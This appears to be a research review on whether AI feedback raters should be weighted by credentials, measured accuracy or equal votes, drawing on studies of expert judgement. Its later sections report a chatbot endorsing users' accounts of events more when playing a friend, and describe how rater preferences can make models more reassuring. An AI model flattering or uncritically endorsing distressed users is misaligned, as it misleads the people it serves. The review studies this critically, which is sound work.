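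Companies that sell expert ratings have a commercial interest in this view. 凤凰网 reports that data vendors all advertise their experts' impressive CVs. Investors valued one vendor, Mercor, at $10 billion in 2025. Vendors also recruited the raters for several of the datasets that present expert judgement as the mark of quality. Scale AI recruited them for NVIDIA's science and coding comparisons, and Surge AI for Meta's multimodal benchmark, which needed specialists in 30 college subjects. The vendors' interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and buyers keep paying for experts even though lay raters would cost less. But buyers can't easily tell good ratings from bad ones on hard-to-check tasks, so continued sales are weaker evidence of quality than they would be for a product whose faults are easy to see.

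### Only measured accuracy should count

Tetlock shares this view with the mathematician Roger Cooke and the ecologist Mark Burgman. Cooke weights experts in risk assessments by their scores on questions with known answers. Burgman argues in *Trusting Judgements* that rank and reputation are poor guides to how well an expert will judge. All three developed their ideas while working on forecasts and risk estimates, and others have applied them to AI ratings.

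They reason that a developer wants ratings to be right, and that a credential is useful only as evidence of that. It is often poor evidence, as Tetlock found when further qualifications added almost nothing to professionals' accuracy. A developer can measure accuracy itself, for example by mixing seed questions, which have known answers, in with the real ones. If all this is correct, a developer should weight people by their scores and ignore their diplomas, because a diploma adds no information once the score is known.

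The view has the attraction of supplying an actual number. Suppose that raters make their mistakes independently and that each is equally accurate whichever answer happens to be right. Then the best weight in a vote for a rater with accuracy $p$ is

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her vote for B counts as evidence for A.

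The pharmacist's weight is 1.73, based on her 85% track record and not on her licence. If the three lay raters are each right 60% of the time on such questions, each gets a weight of 0.41, for a total of 1.22, and A wins. Starting from even odds, the four votes make A about 63% likely to be the better answer. But if the lay raters are each right 65% of the time, their combined weight is 1.86 and B narrowly wins.

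Her 85% comes from settled drug questions, so it may not hold for the disputed question, which is unsettled. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, define expertise so that a rater's reliability varies with the question as well as the person. The same pharmacist might therefore deserve a high weight on drug interactions and a low one on tax. An ideal system would send every question to whoever is most reliable on it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody can directly observe this reliability in real people, and they leave open how to estimate it.

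Statisticians have long studied how to estimate raters' reliability without an answer key. Daniels-Koch and Freedman cite three earlier attempts to combine labels from people of unknown skill, including *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) by Jacob Whitehill and colleagues. Huang and colleagues use a version of the same idea. Their algorithm uses the votes to guess the better answer to each question, then measures how often each rater agrees with those guesses. It uses these agreement rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In *REALM* (2026), the model learns a single expertise score for each rater during training, along with the task itself.

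These methods would let a developer weight raters by something like accuracy on hard-to-check tasks, where credentials would otherwise be the only guide. They work only if raters who agree with each other tend to be right. If lay raters regularly prefer reassuring answers about medicines, they will agree with each other and disagree with the pharmacist, and the algorithm may well rate the pharmacist as unreliable. A developer could write the answer key instead, but then a rater's score measures how well she agrees with the developer. OpenAI did something close to this in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. As Coyne recounts, the researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and said openly that they were training the model on their own preferences. That is a sensible way to find people who will apply a company's rules,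 but it wouldn't help much with finding people who know more about drugs than the company's researchers do.

### Many raters with equal weights are enough

The argument for counting everyone equally goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if every voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each lay rater is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time. A group of about 25 matches the pharmacist's 85%, and a group of 101 reaches 98%. So if lay raters are slightly better than chance and their errors are independent, a developer who wants better labels can hire more raters instead of ranking the ones it has.

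Equal weights also avoid relying on noisy measurements of accuracy. A rater who gets 17 of 20 seed questions right could have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Across that range, the formula for the best weight gives anything from 0.6 to 2.9. A developer who trusts these estimates too much can get worse results than one who weights all raters equally.

Anthropic reasoned partly along these lines in 2022. Coyne quotes its researchers as hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset. They let raters decide what counted as helpful or harmless and didn't filter them by how much they agreed. But they chose raters partly for the sophistication of their conversations and banned a few whose work was very poor.

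Another argument for equal weights is based on what users know. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users "the best experts" on answers to their own questions. A user knows what she meant and why she needed the answer, and if she works in a specialised field she may know the subject better than any hired rater. If an answer is meant to serve the person who asked, other people's credentials don't entitle them to overrule her judgement of it. ChatGPT already collects such judgements by occasionally showing users two answers and recording which they prefer.

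But Cai and Li don't trust every click, since users have no particular reason to choose carefully. They propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's answers more often than a careless one. In their formula, the chance that a user picks model A's answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $p$ is the share of people who would prefer A's answer, and $\eta$ runs from 0 for a user who clicks at random to 1 for one who pays full attention. If 70% of people would prefer A's answers, a fully attentive user picks them 70% of the time and a half-attentive one 60%. The developer estimates $\eta$ from each user's history and discards the casual users. This moves some way towards weighting by measured accuracy, though it measures care and not knowledge.

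Another argument, based on fairness, doesn't depend on the raters being right. Coyne describes using raters as a "mini-legislature", a random and representative group whose decisions bind the developer because of whom the group represents. Raters in this role would each get one vote, as members of a legislature do. He recommends this for questions such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy, but not for questions about medication doses.

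If the four votes in the drug case count equally, B wins three to one. A supporter of equal weights could fairly object that four raters are too few and ask for a hundred more. If those hundred make their mistakes independently, their majority will probably be right. But if most of them simply like to hear that the drugs are safe, they will make the same mistake, known as a shared error, and hiring more raters like them will make the developer more confident in it. Giving users' ratings more weight has a similar problem. The woman who asked about the two drugs can judge better than anyone whether the answer was clear and dealt with her situation. But she asked because she didn't know whether the combination was safe, and comparing two answers doesn't tell her.

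### Groups should be kept apart

Some researchers argue that there is not always one verdict to find, even among qualified people, although all the arguments so far assume there is. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score the same AI answers and often got very different scores. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person in distress close the chat and not come back. The third asked whether the advice would suit people from different cultures. A reasonable psychiatrist could work by any of these standards.

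Jafari and colleagues argue that if two experts each apply a defensible standard and a developer averages their scores, the result is a standard that neither expert holds and nobody chose. The average also affects which mistakes the model will make and who will suffer from them. A model that always sends people to a professional may fail those who can't afford one, while one that refers people less readily may fail someone in a crisis. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice and want developers to make it openly. They think longer discussion between the experts wouldn't solve the problem, because it would produce conformity or require one expert to give up a professional philosophy.

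*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about experts who assess business proposals. These assessments depend on experience and on trade-offs between values, so disagreement can reflect real differences in professional judgement, and a model may have no single stable standard to learn. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) extends the objection beyond experts to subjective tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic, where a majority vote can silence minority groups. Measures of agreement make this worse, because the easiest way to raise them is to remove the people who disagree.

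The proposed alternatives vary. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers at least record which raters disagree, what they disagree about and how confident they are before choosing what the system does about it. Jafari and colleagues would ask experts to declare their approach before they start, and label each rating with that approach. They would still average ratings on dimensions where experts agree, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. A more technical option is "jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) explains that this method models every rater separately, and the developer then decides how much weight each demographic group gets when the system makes a judgement.

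In the drug case, the developer would record the pharmacist's preference for A separately from the lay raters' preference for B. The lay raters' votes might go into a record of which answer people find clearer. The developer would probably also want ratings from more health professionals, since they could agree about the evidence and still prefer different answers. A pharmacist might advise against any combination with a plausible risk, while a family doctor who has seen patients suffer without the second drug might accept the risk and monitor it.

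This works less well where the groups disagree about a fact. If the lay raters wrongly believe that the two drugs don't interact, their belief doesn't deserve protection as a perspective. Separation also only postpones the question of weights, since the chatbot must eventually tell the woman something. Jafari and colleagues see a solution for purpose-built tools. The operator of a crisis line, for example, can give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. The operator of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user will be curious or desperate, and Jafari and colleagues leave the choice of standard in that case open.

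### Where the views part

Part of the dispute is about whether forecasting is a fair comparison. People who favour measured accuracy rely heavily on Tetlock, but his experts were predicting events that nobody could yet know about. A pharmacist comparing two answers can draw on much that her profession already knows, so defenders of credentials expect training to help her more than it helped the forecasters. Their opponents can reply that the hard-to-check questions are the ones the profession's knowledge doesn't settle, and that overconfidence is as much a danger for a pharmacist as for a political scientist.

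The case for equal weights depends on lay raters missing different errors, because a larger group will then catch most of them. If they all miss the same ones, the developer needs someone who can see those errors, however that person is chosen. A lay rater who can consult a drug reference may also miss much less than one working from memory. NVIDIA encouraged its raters to check facts on the internet, though it banned them from using language models.

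Giving experts more weight is simplest if they share a standard. One pharmacist's ratings can then represent those of many, and averaging the ratings of several pharmacists removes individual mistakes. If they don't share a standard, giving one pharmacist more weight favors her particular approach to risk, and a developer who hired a different pharmacist would train a different model.

The disagreement about what a credential adds is partly about how much the developer already knows about the rater. A licence could be informative when the developer knows nothing else about her, but add very little once 200 of her answers have been scored. Its usefulness also depends on whether she really has it, which a developer who relies on claimed credentials hasn't established.

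Finally, if credentials lose their influence, something else must replace them when the answers are unknown, and every alternative relies on an assumption. Seed questions help only if skill on settled questions carries over to unsettled ones. Scoring raters by their agreement with each other works only if the crowd is right more often than not, and an answer key written by the developer is no better than the developer's own knowledge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes weighting people by consistency, and a strict version of this proposal disqualifies a rater for poor consistency of any one kind. That would remove people who are guessing, but a rater who always prefers the more reassuring answer would pass.

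## Whether the forecasting result carries over to judging AI answers

Tetlock's findings about expert forecasters apply almost directly when raters judge answers that are themselves forecasts. If someone asks a chatbot whether house prices will fall, a rater comparing two replies has to make a forecast too. Defenders of credentials object that raters often judge claims that are already true or false, whereas Tetlock's experts were predicting the unknown. For those claims, whether the findings carry over depends on who took part in the forecasting studies and why the experts did badly.

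### Selected generalists and narrow samples

The generalists who forecast about as well as experts were superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy, while the educated public did much worse. Developers don't usually choose lay raters for their accuracy, so the superforecasters' success doesn't justify trusting lay raters who haven't been tested, though it is a good reason to test them.

Comparisons among experts have a statistical weakness. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and it shrinks when a study covers only a narrow range of people. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall, it is a much weaker guide to who plays best. If the correlation in the whole population is $r$, and credentials in the study vary only $u$ times as much as they do in the population, the study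 should find roughly

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

provided that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. Suppose credentials and accuracy correlate at 0.5 among people in general, and a researcher recruits only professionals, whose credentials vary a third as much. The expected correlation falls to 0.19. The researcher would need more than 200 participants to detect it reliably, and with 20 would probably report that credentials made no difference. A weak correlation among pharmacists is thus quite compatible with a large gap between pharmacists and tax lawyers on a question about drugs.

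### When experience builds skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined why some professionals have excellent judgement and others only think they do. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in people's intuitions, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure. They expected to disagree but both concluded that good judgement requires a situation regular enough to offer reliable cues and an adequate chance to learn them.

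Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers who questioned them closely identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A share trader has no such cues to learn, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

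Kahneman and Klein also think Tetlock's experts failed at long-term forecasts because history is too complex for anyone to predict that far ahead. If they are right, his result reflects the difficulty of long-term forecasting and is no reason to doubt a pharmacist's judgement about a well-studied pair of drugs.

The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Kahneman and Klein report that his good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, while his poor performers included stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise largely because they had studied different kinds of work.

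Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. This is a problem for weighting raters by credentials, because a licence covers a whole profession and its holder may be skilled in only parts of it.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth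 and his co-authors call such an environment "wicked". In a "kind" environment, people learn in a situation that closely matches the one where they use what they have learned.

### Which kinds of rating meet the conditions

Of the experts who might rate AI answers, programmers probably get the most useful feedback on their judgement. A software engineer finds out within minutes whether her code runs, and does so thousands of times in a career, so her sense that a piece of AI-written code will fail deserves some trust. But AI developers need her judgement least here, since a computer can run the code. It is harder to check whether the code will be easy to maintain in five years, but she has had much less feedback on that.

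A pharmacist can judge a well-documented drug interaction without having seen it in her own patients, because she can remember or look up the findings from other people's trials and reports. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, and a profession's records can make up for much of the missing personal feedback. But there are few records on the disputed pair of drugs. Her own experience won't help much either, because a patient who reacts badly may go to a hospital without telling her, and may have reacted to something else. She still knows more than a lay rater about how the body processes drugs, which should help her reason about the answers, but she may never have found out whether she was right about a case like this one.

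Expert judgement looks less reliable for answers about mental health, law and investment, since psychiatrists, court judges and stockbrokers are among Shanteau's poor performers. The three psychiatrists who scored the same AI answers so differently work in a field where clinicians seldom learn what would have happened if they had said something else. Lawyers' reliability probably varies by task, as auditors' does. A lawyer may be reliable about whether a contract lacks a standard clause, but much less so about how a court would read an ambiguous one.

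Rating is a poor way to learn, because people who compare answers to hard questions hardly ever find out which answer was right. A thousand hours of practice may make them faster without making them more accurate. If a company tells a rater only how often she agrees with her colleagues, she will learn to predict her colleagues. Rating could even repeat the typhoid doctor's mistake. If raters favour reassuring answers, training makes the model more reassuring, the raters like the new model better, and its higher scores appear to confirm their judgement.

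Raters have one advantage over forecasters. Shanteau found that experts do better when what they are judging doesn't change, and an AI answer is a fixed text that a rater can reread and check against a reference book.

### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

If experts forecast poorly only because the future is unpredictable, the best-regarded experts should do better than others on questions of fact. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked 123 professionals such questions at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The participants worked in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology, and ranged from relative novices to people with 50 years of experience.

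The participants first described their training and careers to one another. Each then privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do on the test questions. A person's status was the average score the others gave them. The group then got five to ten questions in its own field, with answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each question, participants gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then looked at each other's estimates, in most cases discussed them, and answered again in private.

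People largely agreed about who was an expert. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, and agreement was strong even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard each other's introductions for only about a minute each. More experienced people generally had higher status.

Status was a poor guide to accuracy. The table shows the correlation between status and each person's average error, so a negative number means that higher-status people tended to be closer to the truth.

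| Workshop | People | First answers | Answers after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't identify the accurate people in a group, and that only testing everyone can. But groups this small were unlikely to produce a significant result even if status helped. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach 0.444 in either direction to be significant, and the risk analysts' second figure was −0.441.

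Burgman and colleagues don't pool the workshops, but averaging their figures, weighted by the number of people in each workshop, gives a correlation between status and error of about −0.18 both before and after discussion. If status and error are roughly normally distributed, the higher-status person in a random pair would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. The margin of error runs from almost no correlation to about −0.37, which would raise the 56% to 62%. A small real advantage for high-status experts is quite possible, but it would be a weak reason to let one eminent colleague overrule several others.

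These figures concern reputation, which was only weakly related to qualifications in four of the six workshops. In two of those four, everyone had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so the narrow-range problem applies again. The workshops also didn't include members of the public for comparison. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts estimated facts in their own field better than lay people did.

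They also found that a group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as its best-regarded member. The comparison is a little unfair, because that member's answers came from before the discussion, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. Among the frog ecologists, several of the most experienced people improved the most, so that group's correlation moved far in their favour. Experienced people may sometimes know the answer but misunderstand the question, and a rater working alone has nobody to point this out.

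Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found much the same with short-range forecasts. Burgman was one of the researchers, so this is not an entirely independent check. They asked 76 people 14 questions about coming events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. They could eventually score 13 of the questions. Doctors and professors were no more accurate than the other participants. Across five topics, the correlation between self-rated expertise and error ranged from −0.01 to −0.17, again slightly in the experts' favour and again not significant.

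Hemming and colleagues also asked people to name experts and novices. The six named novices who took part may have been slightly less accurate than the 13 named experts, but the numbers are too small to tell. People named 85 men and 37 women as experts, although the women in the study were more accurate on average than the men. Small groups were a safer choice than any individual. After discussion, the averages of six of the eight randomly formed groups beat three quarters of the individual participants, and the average of all 58 people who stayed to the end was no better than a typical average from a group of five to nine.

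### Judging whether a study will hold up

Judging whether a published experiment would give the same result if repeated is closer to rating an AI answer. The judge can examine a text for weaknesses, and the underlying claim is already true or false, although chance and the second laboratory's skill also affect the outcome.

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to forecast the results of repeats of well-known experiments in mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original. Five of the repeats had reported results by the time of the paper, and none succeeded on either measure. The researchers' average Brier score was 0.40, worse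 than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Some credentials went with greater accuracy and others did not. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure of how many frequently cited papers a person has written, were slightly more accurate. People judging work in their own specialism were, if anything, less accurate, averaging 0.61 on statistical significance against 0.52 for other researchers (lower is better). Established researchers did better than trainees on significance, scoring 0.43 against 0.51, but the typical trainee did better on effect sizes. More confident people were less accurate.

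All five replications failed, however, so anyone pessimistic about cancer research would have scored well without knowing anything about the experiments. The specialists may have scored poorly only because they had more faith in their own field. The trainees were also not lay people, since they came from competitive molecular biology programmes.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used a better mix of outcomes. Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, judged 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that other scientists had already retested. Their average judgement was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. Most measures of experience were not clearly related to accuracy. Self-rated expertise on a particular claim helped only slightly, if at all.

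Knowledge of statistics was more useful. Participants who scored higher on statistical questions in a quiz beforehand tended to make smaller errors after discussion (a correlation of −0.52). The correlation with error in their first answers was weaker (−0.36) and not significant. Scores on a quiz about earlier replication projects were less predictive. Burgman was again among the researchers, and with only 25 people and many possible predictors, some of these results may be flukes. But it makes sense that statistical skill would help someone judge an experiment in an unfamiliar field. A developer might likewise learn more from testing whether raters can spot a weak argument than from asking what they studied.

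Wintle and colleagues also cite two studies in which people without a doctorate or similar training predicted better than chance whether findings would replicate. That favours using lay raters when a claim comes with its evidence in a readable form. It gives less reason to use them for an AI answer that states a dose but leaves out the warning.

### Seniority and the quality of peer review

Scientific peer review is also close to rating, because reviewers assess the quality of someone else's text, usually without an answer key. Some journal editors interviewed for *Journal editors’ perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* believe that the best reviewers are experienced authors with strong publication records.

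The records of one medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, offer little support for that belief. Its editors score every review from 1 to 5. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the scores of 2,856 reviews with the backgrounds of their 306 reviewers. Academic rank, training in how to appraise research and having led a funded project made no difference. People at university hospitals wrote somewhat better reviews, as did people less than ten years out of training in a simple comparison. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a model using all the background information would have picked the acceptable one only 52% of the time.

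The range of review quality was narrow here too, because the journal stops using people who regularly write poor reviews. Only 189 of the 2,856 reviews were unsatisfactory. Background might be more informative about people who haven't yet been screened, such as the applicants a developer chooses from when it recruits raters.

Callaham and Tercier found four earlier studies, none of which showed that senior academics write better reviews. In one, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders had the lowest proportion of good reviews. In another, at the *BMJ*, younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics did better, but the two factors explained only 2% of the variation in quality. A third found that reviewers from leading universities did better. More recently, *Measuring the developmental function of peer review* examined how well review reports from 740 journals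 help authors improve their work. Reviewers with more than 18 years of seniority scored slightly lower than the most junior group in all four areas of research.

Some computer scientists nevertheless blame inexperienced reviewers for poor reviewing at AI conferences. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) cites reviews as short as 17 words that recommended rejection, often from people who admitted they didn't know the subject. Conferences had recruited many such reviewers to fill a shortage, without first checking how well they could review.

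Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, tested reviewers before recruiting them. They invited master's and junior doctoral students to review one unpublished paper each, and 134 did. Most of those invited didn't meet the usual requirements for reviewers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers, with help from the papers' authors, chose the 52 students who had written the best reviews and added them to the conference's pool of about 3,000 reviewers. Senior committee members later rated these students' conference reviews at an average of 2.26 out of 3, against 2.08 for the regular reviewers.

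The test alone may not explain that lead. The students also had a mentor, extra reminders and a request to fix common faults in their first drafts. Their reviews were two thirds longer, which may have impressed the committee. Nearly all the students came from five top American universities, which is a kind of credential. Still, the result shows that a short test of the actual work can find good reviewers whom the usual requirements would exclude.

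Most of this evidence depends on what editors and other senior scientists consider a good review. They may reward thoroughness and tact, which a junior reviewer with more time can supply, and fail to notice whether the reviewer was right about the paper. Even the combined judgement of reviewers has done badly when researchers have compared it with an outside standard. *Strengthening Subcommunities* reports that average ratings at the 2014 NeurIPS conference had no correlation with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Citations are a rough measure of quality, though, since papers on fashionable topics also tend to be cited more.

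### A qualification that did predict accuracy

Formal training made a clear difference in a study of wound care. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, showed 481 German clinicians 30 photographs of chronic wounds and asked whether each wound had maceration, the softening and swelling of tissue after long contact with fluid. About half were dermatologists, dermatologists in training or nurses with a certificate in wound care. This group was right 85% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the other doctors and nurses, so it made a little over half as many mistakes.

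The advantage was still about eight percentage points after the researchers adjusted for age, confidence, years of work and other differences. Neither years of work nor a focus on wound care made a difference. This loosely fits the other studies, in which training in a skill the task requires, such as statistics for judging experiments, sometimes goes with better judgement, while seniority seldom does. A developer who wants to use credentials would probably do better to ask whether the pharmacist has training in drug interactions than how long she has been a pharmacist.

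Clinicians who were more confident were also more accurate, which was not true of the cancer researchers. This may be because the wound task gave people reliable cues, whereas the cancer researchers were guessing the outcomes of experiments that rarely get repeated.

The study has the large, varied sample that Burgman's workshops lacked, but its answer key favours the qualified group. Doctors don't usually confirm maceration with a laboratory test, so the study took the unanimous views of six wound experts as the correct answers. These experts held the same certificate as the qualified nurses, so part of the 12-point gap may reflect the two groups' shared idea of what counts as maceration. Kücking and colleagues also left out any photograph on which the six experts disagreed, though such cases most resemble the hard-to-check questions for which developers need human raters.

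## What experts catch in AI answers that lay raters miss

Replicated experiments and wound photographs are only proxies for AI answers. In a handful of studies, researchers showed actual AI answers to experts and lay raters, and the two groups' verdicts ranged from nearly the same to opposite. The groups agreed most on ordinary questions and least when an answer's faults didn't make it less appealing. Some researchers also gave the experts more time or firmer instructions, so training isn't always the only difference between the groups.

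### Everyday questions

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, checked some of the early votes against more careful judgements, using a random sample of 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written which, and used a search engine to check the facts. GPT-4 judged the contests too. The models are now several generations old, but the table still shows how often different kinds of judges agree.

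| Who agreed with whom | Contests with Llama-2-13B | Contests with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Users and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| First and second expert | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 and users | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 and first expert | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 and second expert | 78.5% | 79.3% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the users' votes are of decent quality. They estimate that experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often than they agreed with users, and they attribute most of this gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The gap varied widely. It was over 14 points in the Llama contests but only about one point in the GPT-3.5 contests, where users agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

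These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Users preferred it to Llama in 81% of contests, and the two experts did so in 89% and 87%. If everyone had voted at those rates without reading the answers, users and experts would still have agreed about 74% of the time (ignoring ties). Their actual agreement of 73% and 78% therefore shows little beyond a shared preference for the stronger model. For the GPT-3.5 contests, the same calculation gives 69%, and users agreed with the experts clearly more often than that.

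The experts' stronger preference for GPT-4-Turbo fits the explanation about missed errors. A weaker model presumably gets more facts wrong, and readers who don't check will miss more of its errors. But the experts were told to check and spent three to five minutes on each contest, while a user can vote after a glance. The questions also ranged from programming to poetry and medicine, so a Berkeley graduate student was a credentialed expert on only some of them. A patient lay rater with a search engine might have caught much of what the experts did.

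In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for questions about images, with PhD students as the experts. On 100 contests, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. They also ranked the AI models from the users' votes and again from 516 expert judgements, and the two rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.87).

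A crowd can produce a good ranking from poor individual votes because many of the mistakes cancel out. That is enough for a leaderboard, but not for training if the mistakes have a pattern, because a reward model learns whatever features tend to win votes. Users favoured longer answers, for example, especially in open-ended tasks such as captioning a picture, and the model InternVL owed much of its high rank for captions to its style. The experts may have had the same weakness, since their ranking closely matched the users'.

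### Replies to people in distress

Emotional support is harder to judge, because a reply can comfort someone and still do them a disservice. Suppose a man writes that his sister forgot his birthday because she has never cared about him. An AI model can soothe him by saying his hurt is understandable, reframe what happened by suggesting that she may be overwhelmed at work, or endorse his interpretation by agreeing that she doesn't care.

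Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured these three behaviours in about 9,000 replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Its replies were more soothing in both roles than by default. It also endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and endorsed less and reframed more as a therapist. It agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

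Two raters from a university's counselling programme then coded 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults rated 90, including those 60. About three lay raters saw each reply, the same number as in the drug case. The rating form split each behaviour into three parts, and raters marked whether each part was present. For endorsement, the parts were agreeing with the user's explanation, agreeing with the user's moral view of other people, and heightening the emotion.

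The trained raters agreed in 30 cases that a part of endorsement was present, and lay majorities spotted it in 18 of them (60%, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%). Lay majorities spotted 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing. When the trained raters agreed that a part of endorsement was absent, lay majorities also agreed 86% of the time. Their usual mistake was therefore to miss endorsement, and they seldom reported it when it was absent.

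Their overall ratings showed even less difference between the replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay raters gave the default replies an average of 2.73 for helpfulness, the friend's replies 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. Training a model on those scores would do little to replace the friend's habits with the therapist's. The lay raters did notice some difference in manner, since they correctly guessed which role the model was playing 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

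This limits how much a developer can gain by splitting one broad question into narrower ones. Coyne recounts that DeepMind took this approach in 2022, asking raters whether answers broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. The lay raters of emotional support were also asked narrow questions, and their majority votes still missed two cases in five.

More lay raters might help, depending on why they miss cases. If each person misses cases independently, a 60% success rate for a majority of three implies that each person spots about 57% of them, and a majority of 101 would catch about nine in ten. But some endorsement may sound so warm and reasonable that hardly any lay reader notices it, and a panel of 101 would miss those cases too. With only about three ratings per reply, it is hard to tell which is happening.

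The trained raters are also an unreliable standard. On endorsement, they agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40, where 0 is chance. The lay raters' average agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.41, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because averages are steadier than individual ratings. A single lay rater's endorsement scores were close to useless, with a reliability of 0.08, but a small lay group's ratings carried some of the same information as the trained pair's.

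Endorsement isn't always a fault, either. Someone whose employer has cheated her may be right to blame him, and a reply that keeps offering other perspectives could be maddening. Chi and colleagues measured what the replies contained but didn't track what happened to the people who received them. The lay raters were also reading about other people's troubles. A person in distress might be even slower to notice that a chatbot was agreeing with everything she said, or might care more about whether it was right.

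### AI judges beside both groups

Chi and colleagues also had two AI models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, apply the full version of the rating form. On all three behaviours, the models' ratings were closer to the trained raters' average than the lay raters' were.

| Agreement with the trained raters' average (kappa) | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
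| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average of the lay raters | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

A developer who wanted ratings like a counsellor's would apparently have done better to ask either model than three members of the public. The lay raters may have done worse partly because they were inexperienced with the form, since each rated only three replies and used a simplified version. The researchers had also chosen replies with a wide spread of endorsement scores, which tends to make agreement look higher for everyone, the opposite of the narrow-range problem in studies where all the participants have doctorates.

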